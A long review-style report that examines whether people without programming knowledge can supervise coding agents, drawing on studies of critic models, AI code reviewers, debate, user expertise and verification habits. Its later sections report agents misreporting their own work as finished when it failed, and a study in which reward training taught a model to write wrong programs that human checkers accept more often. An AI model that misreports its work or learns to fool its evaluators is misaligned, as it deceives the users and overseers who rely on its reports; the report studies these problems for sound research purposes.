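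The builder's programs were all correct, so the experiment shows how well the tests would catch a fault introduced later, not whether a second agent would catch the builder's own mistakes. Both sets of tests detected most of the seeded faults equally often, so those faults made no difference to the comparison.

Agents that worked from the specification before seeing the code also asked about points the specification left open, raising at least one question in 91% of their runs. These questions could be passed to the user. However, none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, although the bakery owner could have answered the same question about her customers' orders.

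### Critics that help people review code

The reviewing agents in these workflows developed from critic models, which researchers first built to help human reviewers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, CriticGPT. Contractors were grading ChatGPT's code so that OpenAI could train ChatGPT on their grades, but they missed many bugs, so the researchers trained CriticGPT to point bugs out.

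Most of CriticGPT's training data came from bugs that contractors deliberately added to code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used its scores to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

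OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with help from CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, outperformed people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

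CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than the human reviewers did. People who worked with it wrote more complete reviews than people alone, and included fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The people contributed mainly by deleting bad comments, which required understanding the code. The bakery owner would have to accept or reject the whole list. The experiments are also old and used mostly short pieces of code, never a whole project.

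Current AI reviewers can open a whole project and run tests, but they still miss many faulty changes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models to review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. The two smaller models accepted about half of the wrong changes at the same setting.

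If one change in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, 83% of changes are correct without any review. Of the changes that Opus accepts at high effort, 91% are correct, which is worth the roughly 12 cents each review costs. But at these rates, about a third of the changes it rejects would be correct, and the bakery owner couldn't tell which ones. Asking Opus again might not help her either, since it gave the same verdict in all 20 reviews that the researchers repeated.

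The stricter standard may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checks, so the reviewers may have been reasonable to accept some of those changes.

### Whether AI advice helps people who cannot judge it

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 paid raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by agents. One form of help showed raters up to three answers from the model Claude Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Overall, groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without this help and 61.7% with it. Their accuracy rose by about 7 points on the questions that Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. The comparison can't prove that the help caused these differences, but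 they are consistent with raters moving towards the model's answers whether or not those answers were right.

How an agent presents its advice seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it displayed only search results and evidence, their trust was better placed. For the bakery's backups, that would mean showing the owner a restored order next to the original instead of a message that the backups are working.

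Having two agents argue opposite sides may also help users judge the work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading AI arguments. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, the share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which could be the wrong one, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This gives the bakery owner a reason to have two agents argue about whether the site is ready. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and none of the debates was about code.

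### Reviewers with the same blind spots

In the healthcare project, Claude models built the software, reviewed it and carried out the audits. Only the council included models from other companies. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the reviewers may therefore miss the same problems as the builder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more if the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The overlap is also greater among more accurate models, so it may not go away as models improve.

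The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have another company's model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. The origin of some of the study's records is also uncertain. In Sion and April's experiment, the model from another company detected fewer faults than the builder's own model in a fresh context.

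Shi and colleagues found that the mistakes of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated more strongly with each other (0.60) than either model's did with those of the human raters (0.41). A person may therefore notice a mistake that a second model would miss. A non-programmer is most likely to do this in areas she knows about, so the bakery owner should keep testing refunds even after three agents have approved the work.

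### What reaches the user for a decision

If the reviewing agents' tests alone decide what goes live, they can block good software. When Sion and April required programs to pass every test from the most thorough verifier before release, 14 of 15 programs failed at least one test, although all were correct. Most of the failures came from the researchers' own test system, which could not run certain tests and recorded them as failed. Once those tests ran properly, the requirement still blocked 8 of the 15 programs.

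In one case, the builder spotted the problem with the test system and refused to change its code. Sion and April conclude that the person should see which tests the builder disputes, and why, instead of a bare instruction to block the release. But the builder objected that someone had called the verifier's "parametrized test functions" without their arguments. The bakery owner couldn't settle that dispute, and a plainer explanation would come from one of the two agents in it. Sion and April say researchers still need to test whether reports of disputed tests lead people to better release decisions.

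Their proposed report would also list anything unverified, which could be easier for her to act on. If the list included an untested case, such as two customers paying for the last Saturday slot at the same moment, she could still open the site and take payment at the counter until someone tested it.

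## Does the user's own knowledge still decide the result?

All four kinds of help still depend on the user, who has to answer questions, pick the right refund, correct a plan or decide what goes live. Some people expect this need to shrink as agents improve, until the agent supplies the missing judgement and anyone can build software. Others expect agents to keep amplifying the user's own knowledge, so that people who know little about a task will keep getting little out of them.

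A good argument supports the first expectation. Much of what the bakery owner leaves out is routine for an experienced engineer, who would back up the orders without being told. A model trained on the work of such engineers could learn to do the same. Once a company builds a safeguard into its agent, every user gets it, including those who would never have asked for it. For example, Anthropic added deletion protection to Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, after a user accidentally removed files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*).

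Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told Nolan that Cowork was meant to make things "much easier for non-programmers". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. That period is almost over, but the strongest of the nine models Zeng and colleagues tested still failed more than four in five attempts at a long chain of requests. Cherny and Amodei also have a product to sell. But Nolan reports that people with no programming background were already using Claude Code to file taxes and monitor tomato plants.

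### An app for school trips

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes a project that seems to support the first expectation. Cristina Mancas, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, wanted an app for managing school trips. She wrote a description in Romanian and gave it to Google AI Studio, which built a web app in about seven minutes. The app had forms for pupils, classes and trips, and reports on who had not paid. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, needed about four hours to build a comparable app himself.

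The agent also added useful features nobody had asked for, such as a payment status that showed unpaid trips in red. When a teacher added pupils to a class, the app listed only those who were old enough and not yet in another class that year. Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can vibe code successfully.

However, the teacher was not a typical beginner. She was skilled at using apps made with Microsoft Access, a database program, and had just finished an online course in Google's AI tools. Her description specified that a class has 10 to 27 pupils, that a pupil can belong to only one class in a calendar year, and that two schools can share a name only if they are in different places. It also specified which forms should open inside others. Her co-author added four technical requirements, including one that makes the database reject references to missing records, so that nobody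 can enter a trip for a class that doesn't exist. He also inspected the database and its queries afterwards.

Testing the app took the two of them more than 24 hours, and they found many faults:

- The calendar blocked birth dates that broke the rules, but the app accepted the same dates if someone typed them in.
- The list of pupils who had not paid on time included everyone registered for a trip.
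- The headings in a table of totals had shifted by one column, so the figures stood under the wrong headings.
- The app advertised a backup in Access format, but nobody could obtain one.
- A class from the 2025 school year could go on a trip in 2030, or in the year 1.

Mancas and Mancas had left the rule about trip dates out of the description because they thought it was trivial to infer, but the agent did not infer it. Anyone would notice that a trip in the year 1 is wrong, but it takes some knowledge of the school to see that a class from 2025 can't go on a trip in 2027.

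The case therefore only partly supports the first expectation. The agent saved hours of programming, but the teacher supplied the rules, a specialist strengthened them, and both had to look for faults. A more capable agent might have inferred the missing rule. The case can't show how much the specialist's four requirements mattered, because it covers only one app and no version was built without his help.

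### What experienced developers do

Experienced developers still supervise coding agents closely, which suggests that the agents don't supply all the necessary judgement. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience and surveyed another 99. All 13 kept some control over how the agent wrote the code. The 11 who were building new features also controlled the design, usually by writing the plan. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

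Nine of the developers worked in areas they knew well and carefully reviewed every change. Three others worked on unfamiliar tasks, so their position was closer to the bakery owner's. They did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and the program's output with suspicion. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and one tracked down a fault with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. They could do this because they knew what generally goes wrong in software. By contrast, Huang and colleagues cite a study of vibe coding in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the agent.

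Eleven of the 13 developers and 65 of the 99 survey respondents described their "domain expertise" as critical. The study's term includes the ability to understand and debug code, so it covers programming knowledge as well as domain knowledge in this report's sense. On domain knowledge specifically, 15 respondents considered agents unsuitable for business logic and other tasks that require knowledge of the field, and only 2 considered them suitable. The bakery's refund rules are an example of business logic.

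Huang and colleagues did not measure whether closer control led to better software. They also collected their data between August and October 2025, and expect newer agents to need less line-by-line review. Experience doesn't guarantee that an agent will help. In a randomised trial cited by Huang and colleagues, experienced developers took 19% longer on their own projects when allowed to use AI, possibly because they had knowledge of those projects that the AI could not access.

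*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) shows where users draw on this knowledge when they supervise an agent. The researchers recruited 20 experienced developers and excluded one who could not use their regular agent during the session. The other 19 each spent about 40 minutes on a task of their own, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers compared the diagrams with an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, and identified seven stages of supervision. The right-hand column below applies these stages to the bakery owner.

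| Stage | What the developers did | What the bakery owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Set goals, limits, success criteria and a technical approach | Set the goals and business rules |
| Monitor | Read the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Notice when the agent misunderstands the bakery |
| Wait | Left the agent to work | The same |
| Review | Inspected code, ran tests and tried the feature | Try the feature |
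| Teach | Told the agent what was wrong and how to change it | Describe what she saw and what she wanted |
| Manual fix | Changed the code themselves | Nothing, unless the fault is in a text or price she can edit |
| Update assets | Saved lessons and rules for later sessions | Save her business rules |

A non-expert user can take part in almost every stage, but usually with only half of what a developer can draw on. The missing half probably matters most during review. In a first sample of 30 Reddit threads among developers, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervision, of which 366 concerned review and only 40 concerned manual fixes. What developers write about may differ from how they spend their time, but the counts are some evidence that being unable to edit code is a smaller handicap than being unable to judge it.

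The discussions also show developers using programming knowledge to limit an agent before it starts. One listed the files the agent could change, the expected behaviour and what had to stay untouched. Another defined a task as finished only when a particular test passed and nothing outside a particular file had changed. The bakery owner could write "don't change how refunds work", but she wouldn't know which files that covers. Some developers also rejected working code because it was repetitive or needlessly complicated, problems she wouldn't see.

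Developers are handing some of this supervision, most often reviewing, to other agents. Some reported that a good plan let an agent run for days without interruption. This partly fits the first expectation, but someone still had to know what to put in the plan. Park and colleagues did not test which ways of supervising produce better software, so their study, like the one by Huang and colleagues, describes what experts do but not how much it helps.

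### Success rates in 400,000 sessions

The largest body of evidence on results comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. The sample includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent. It excludes automated runs and use through other companies' programming tools.

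No researcher read the transcripts. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified them and rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered three signals:

- how precisely the user gave directions
- what the user asked the agent to verify
- whether the user tended to correct the agent, or the agent the user.

The rating applies to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they state exactly which rules a program must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and notice when it handles a month-end case wrongly.

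The model also judged whether users had accomplished what they set out to do. It counted a session as a "verified success" only if it judged the session successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the task, or the user's explicit approval. The researchers left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

Experts might choose different tasks from other users, so Hitzig and colleagues compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value. They estimated the value from what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace. They also compared people in software occupations only with each other, and people outside those occupations only with each other.

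| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

"Trouble" means that the transcript contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without the agent writing any code. Experts ran into trouble less often than novices. Among the sessions with trouble, the experts' tasks had about twice the estimated value of the novices' tasks. If higher value means harder work, the experts recovered more often even though their problems were harder.

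The user's occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Managers may be good at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to tell it when they are satisfied, which can count as evidence of success.

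These results suggest that knowing the task matters more than having a job in software, and that a working grasp of the task brings most of the benefit. Of the 18 percentage points between the novices' rate of verified success and the highest rate, at least 13 separate novices from intermediates. This would be encouraging for the bakery owner, who knows her refund rules thoroughly and, on backups, might need to learn only where to keep copies and how to try restoring one. But the study did not train any novices, so it can't show that an afternoon of learning would raise her success rate.

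Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output from the agent, while an expert's led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference reflects other differences between the sessions. When Hitzig and colleagues controlled for factors such as the type of task and the model, each step up the scale added 9% more actions, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% without the controls.

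The agent took the most actions per prompt, about 16, when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself, so more actions are not always a sign of better supervision. In the average session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The bakery owner's domain knowledge would help her mainly with deciding what to do.

### Which knowledge the ratings measure

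Hitzig and colleagues conclude that domain expertise, rather than coding proficiency, makes people more effective with the tool. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because they did not measure coding proficiency separately and occupation is a poor substitute for it. A biologist who has written data-analysis programs for ten years counts as someone outside software, although she can read the agent's code. People outside software who choose to use a coding agent probably also know more about computers than most others outside software.

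The expertise rating mixes domain knowledge with programming knowledge. When the task is to repair a program, knowing the task includes understanding the program. In the study's example of an expert, the user's request shows deep knowledge of the code and its technical environment. The difference between 15% and 28–33% could therefore come from domain knowledge in some sessions and from programming knowledge in others.

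The bakery owner's rating would depend on the task, even on the same day. She looks like an expert on refunds when she explains that a cake with a name iced on it is not refundable and catches a wrong amount, but like a novice on backups when she asks the agent to make sure no orders get lost. A site needs both, so her success on one is weak evidence that the whole site is safe.

### How the measurements could mislead

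The expertise rating and the verdict on success come from the same transcript, which could make them look more closely related than they are. Suppose the bakery owner asks for something the payment company does not allow. That restriction makes the task fail, and the agent's correction lowers her expertise rating, even if an expert would have failed too. A session that ends well might also lead the model to rate the user's earlier instructions as more precise than they were.

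Asking for checks can affect both how expert a user looks and whether her session counts as a verified success. Two owners might end up with identical refund pages, but one asks the agent to run the tests and save the change, while the other closes her laptop. The first owner looks more expert because of her request, and only her session has the hard evidence needed for a verified success.

This can't easily explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on the measure that doesn't require hard evidence. They failed to reach even partial success in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for intermediate users and above. However, a model reading the transcript also made those judgements.

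Other errors could hide part of the experts' advantage. If the bakery owner writes "Perfect, thank you" about a site that lets strangers read customers' addresses, her approval can count as evidence of success. Novices may be especially likely to approve faulty work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Discernment toolkit*, the biggest barrier heavy users of Claude faced in judging its output was a lack of domain expertise. The measure also takes the user's goal as given, so an owner who asks only for a page that accepts orders can succeed completely without getting backups. The results therefore don't capture the specification gap, because a requirement she never thought of isn't part of her goal.

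It is hard to say how large these errors are. Hitzig and colleagues checked some classifications against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. They also report that a strong reference model agreed with their classifiers on most sessions, but the models could share a bias. They did not treat human judgements as the correct answers, because many sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

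A model can agree reasonably well with people on a narrower question, such as how long a task would have taken without AI. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model's estimates of this correlated strongly with 34 human estimates (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but were typically only within a factor of two to three of them. However, judging how well someone understands refunds or backups is a different skill from estimating hours.

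What happens after the session may matter more to the bakery. Hitzig and colleagues could not see whether anyone used the code later. Much of it may not last, since *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved versions. Novices may also understand their code less than experts do, even when it is just as accurate, as it was in the experiment for *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). That could cause them trouble when the code needs changing. A typical session in the Anthropic data had only about four exchanges, and a cake-ordering site would take many sessions. Storing one price per order could count as a success in the first session and cause trouble months later.

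Anthropic was also studying its own product, and had reason to welcome the finding that people in every major occupation succeed with Claude Code at similar rates. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the researcher Anka Reuel criticises usage reports by AI companies because no independent source can corroborate them. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic describes a later pilot, in spring 2026, in which three outside groups designed and ran their own studies of its usage data: a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. With this kind of access, an outside group could repeat the analysis of expertise using its own definition of success.

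### What newer data add

The sample ends in April 2026, and several stronger models have come out since. No repeat of the measurements seems to have appeared by early December. Anthropic last updated its public dashboard of usage data on 26 June. The company's newer studies cover related questions, but none compares novices with experts in the same way.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were giving autonomy and judgement more weight relative to technical expertise and the ability to do the work. This fits the idea that implementation skills are losing value while judgement keeps it. But employees of an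 AI company have unusual access to technical help, and hiring priorities don't measure how well anyone's software works.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. That result may change, since six months is a short time to finish a paper. All the participants were researchers in their own field, so the trial can't show what domain knowledge contributes. It does show why counting successful sessions is not enough, because people can get more done with an agent without finishing more of what they were working towards.

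### What would settle the question

Hitzig and colleagues suggest that if the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, models are probably beginning to supply the judgement that users now bring. They add that if people outside software complete a growing share of coding sessions successfully, making software could become an ordinary part of work in every field. So far, success rates have risen over seven months both for people in software occupations and for those outside them, but the gap between the two groups has stayed at five percentage points.

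The expertise gap is the more important measure to follow, but it could shrink even if novices' software had not improved. If novices became more willing to approve faulty work, their rate of verified success would rise and the gap would shrink. This could also happen if they learned to ask every agent to run tests, whether or not the tests were any good.

A more convincing test would measure people's knowledge before they start and have independent experts inspect the software months later. It would also separate knowledge of the bakery from knowledge of programming. The bakery owner, a freelance programmer, a relative who knows neither baking nor code, and an engineer who has learned the bakery's rules could each direct the same agent to build the ordering site. Researchers would need many people of each type and would repeat the test with each new generation of models.

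If the relative's sites became as good as the engineer's, the first expectation would be right. If the owner's sites caught up but the relative's and the programmer's did not, agents would have replaced programming knowledge but not domain knowledge. If the owner's sites kept handling refunds correctly but lost orders or exposed customers' addresses, she would still need someone who understands software, no matter how many of her sessions succeeded.

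## Do users notice faults and act on them?

Users' knowledge only helps if they apply it. The bakery owner knows exactly what a customer should get back for a cancelled cake, but that protects nobody if she approves the refund page without trying it. All four kinds of help assume that she will look at what the agent shows her and respond to it, for example by reading its plan, thinking before she answers its questions, and acting on a reviewing agent's warning.

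Losses compound at each step. Suppose a user opens half of the agent's reports, recognises 60% of the faults in those she opens, and gets 80% of the faults she recognises repaired. Then only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the reported faults are repaired. If a clearer display helped her recognise every fault in the reports she opens, this would rise only to 40%, because she would still leave half the reports unopened. Designers who expect users to approve most things unread will therefore prefer safeguards that work without them, such as tests that block a release or safe default settings, to better questions and displays, which depend on users engaging.

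### Knowing the risk and checking for it

Most people who build software with AI know that the code can be wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders in three groups of 54: non-developers with no programming training, novices who had completed courses or small projects, and professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

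| Median agreement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code sometimes looks right but runs wrongly | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Vibe-coded software suits quick prototypes but is often flawed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I carefully test or review the code before I use it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

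The groups did not differ significantly on any of the 12 statements about their experiences and the quality of the code. But they did differ on the last two statements in the table, which concern what people do once something has gone wrong, and in how often they checked code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked, and about 45% of the novices said "often". The non-developers reported checking less often and were the only group in which anyone said "never".

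Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", but they treat it as a hypothesis because people may describe their own checking inaccurately. In the third row of the table, all three groups agreed about equally that they test or review carefully, but a professional may mean reading the code and running a set of tests, while a non-developer may mean clicking through the pages. The statements about risk were also general, so the bakery owner could agree that AI code hides problems without knowing that a database can be open to strangers. She would be as suspicious as an engineer but wouldn't know where to look.

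Practice in programming may explain some of the difference in checking. The researchers controlled for how much participants vibe coded, how long they had done so, and how many hours a week they wrote code in other ways. The three group labels then no longer significantly predicted checking, but the hours of other coding did. Each step up that scale went with 15% higher odds of more frequent checking. The groups may still differ, because the professionals' odds could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% lower than the non-developers' to 134% higher. The link with coding hours may also exist because careful people write more code. But if practice does build the habit of checking, more vibe coding won't necessarily provide that practice, and 46% of the non-developers never coded in any other way.

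Even people who program regularly mostly check AI-written code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from scientists, most at US universities. Each scientist described one recent task and how they decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

| Method of checking | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
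| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other image | 16.2% |
| Running a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% |

These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted only what people wrote. For example, they did not count someone who mentioned looking at a plot as having run the code, although that person must have run it. Still, the figure for automated tests is surprisingly low, given that 29% of the same scientists said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

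The scientists' methods varied little with programming experience. This seems to conflict with the survey of vibe coders, but the study of scientists included no non-developers. All of the scientists programmed, with a median of six years' experience. The two studies also measured different things, since two people can use the same method but one may use it much more often.

Scientists with less programming experience had more confidence in the tool than in their own ability to do the task, while the reverse was true of experienced programmers. The scientists' confidence in their checking was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves than to the method they used, which showed no reliable relationship. The bakery owner may therefore feel sure that she has checked her site properly when she has only opened it. O'Brien and colleagues collected these accounts in the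 summer of 2025, and 62% of the scientists mainly used ChatGPT, so the results may not hold for people who leave an agent working for hours.

A structured process can get people to look more closely, at least at the beginning. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (Martin and Schwander, 2026) surveyed students at a Swiss business school, most of whom had little programming experience. The students had built projects with agents in six phases, which produced specifications, designs and test results they could inspect and change. All 13 who completed the survey agreed that writing a specification had made them clarify their requirements before the agent started.

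But specification and validation were also among the phases the students most often cut short, which they blamed on time pressure, effort and impatience. Eleven of the 13 described a time when they had adopted code without fully understanding it, for reasons that included tiredness in long sessions and features beyond their abilities. Only six had admitted to this when they rated a statement about it. A sample of 13 students from one course can't establish how common the behaviour is, but the gap between their answers suggests that rating scales may make users look more careful than they are.

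### What people take in while an agent writes the code

*(Im)Paired Programming* reports an experiment on how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. The researchers gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming, then 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, two symbols per turn, and a win for completing a row or column. Half the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly, showed them the changes and summarised its work. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to adapt these or write the code themselves. The researchers did not tell the students that a test of understanding would follow.

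The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without being able to open it.

| Correct answers | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
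| What would happen to the site if this code changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The agent's users could barely recognise their own code, scoring close to the 50% they would get by guessing between two versions. They did as well as the others only on the last type of question. *(Im)Paired Programming* suggests that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent may still understand how their site behaves even if they don't know its code. If the second explanation is right, the bakery owner can delegate the code without weakening her ability to judge what the site does.

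In a final task, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the chatbot. Those who had built their game with the agent scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two effects may have cancelled out. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the agent users' more complete programs raised their scores by about 18 points, while their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. The researchers did not randomise how well people understood their code, so this explanation is less certain than the test results.

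Among the agent's users, scores on the first quiz predicted how well they understood the result, but not how accurately they completed the game. A working program was therefore weak evidence of what its maker knew. In Anthropic's session data, by contrast, novices succeeded less often than experts. Differences in knowledge may not have shown up in the game because the researchers had already written out its requirements, which the bakery owner does not have. Nearly 80% of the prompts to the agent simply copied those requirements.

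Most of the agent's users could have examined its changes more closely than they did. The seven who accepted changes file by file at least once averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who at least once let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The seven had also done better on the first quiz, so they may have understood more because they already knew more. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%. Some students saw no reason to review anything because they could preview the website. One rarely reviewed the changes despite believing that this habit would be "detrimental in the long run".

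The students' ratings of their own understanding matched their test results fairly well, so they also knew when it was weak. They still preferred the agent, which they found quicker and easier. Like the vibe coders in the survey, they recognised the problem but did little about it, so telling users that they don't understand their software may not change how they check it.

None of these students was a complete beginner. They averaged more than five years' coding experience, whereas the bakery owner would not understand the code with either tool. Both tools used GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models. The researchers also did not plant faults for the students to find, so the experiment measured something that helps people notice faults rather than whether they notice them.

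### What complaints leave out

Developers object when they see an agent go wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for cases in which a developer had corrected the agent or pushed back, and found 16,118. In 23% of these cases, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when the developer then replied that it still failed. Only 9.33% of the cases were visibly resolved within the conversation. Of those, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the developer, the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the rest.

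The 91.49% figure is partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. The data include only cases where the developer objected, so they leave out any fault that an agent found and fixed before anyone complained. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves in general. It does show that when a developer had noticed a problem, a visible repair usually required the developer to point it out.

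*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* acknowledges that it also misses faults that nobody objected to. This matters little for faults that anyone would report, but a great deal when the user can't see most faults. If a site lets strangers read customers' addresses, an engineer who finds out will complain at once, while the bakery owner will thank the agent because all her pages work. Judging the two sessions by complaints would make hers look better, even though both have the same fault.

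Suppose her site has ten faults, four she could find by using it and six she could not. A new version of the agent avoids three of the four visible faults and none of the hidden ones. Her complaints would fall by 75%, but the number of faults by only 30%. If the company measured progress by complaints, it would think the agent had improved much more than it had.

The same difficulty affects the study's finding that visible problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents probably explain much of the decline, but developers would also have complained less if they had looked less closely. Developers complained less per message in command-line tools, where they tend to hand over larger jobs, than in code editors (0.05 complaints against 0.13). But when something broke in command-line sessions, the damage more often reached beyond the code, to live sites or outside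 services. The researchers doubt that constant review by developers can continue to contain such damage as agents work longer on their own.

### Wrong programs that look right

A model trained on people's approval may learn to produce faults that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They first found that people checking short programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. As an automatic substitute for human approval, they then rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

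Ten students with Python experience judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. The trained model solved hardly any more problems than before, but the students accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, compared with 29.6% before training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort does not explain the increase. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test.

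The result is two years old, and other researchers dispute how much it shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that about a third of the programming problems had reached the model with the end cut off. The model also had to keep its programs short, which may have rewarded dense code that is hard to read.

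In the second half of the original study, models answered questions about long stories, usually without having seen enough of the story to know the answer. When Chandna and colleagues provided the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correct answers. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

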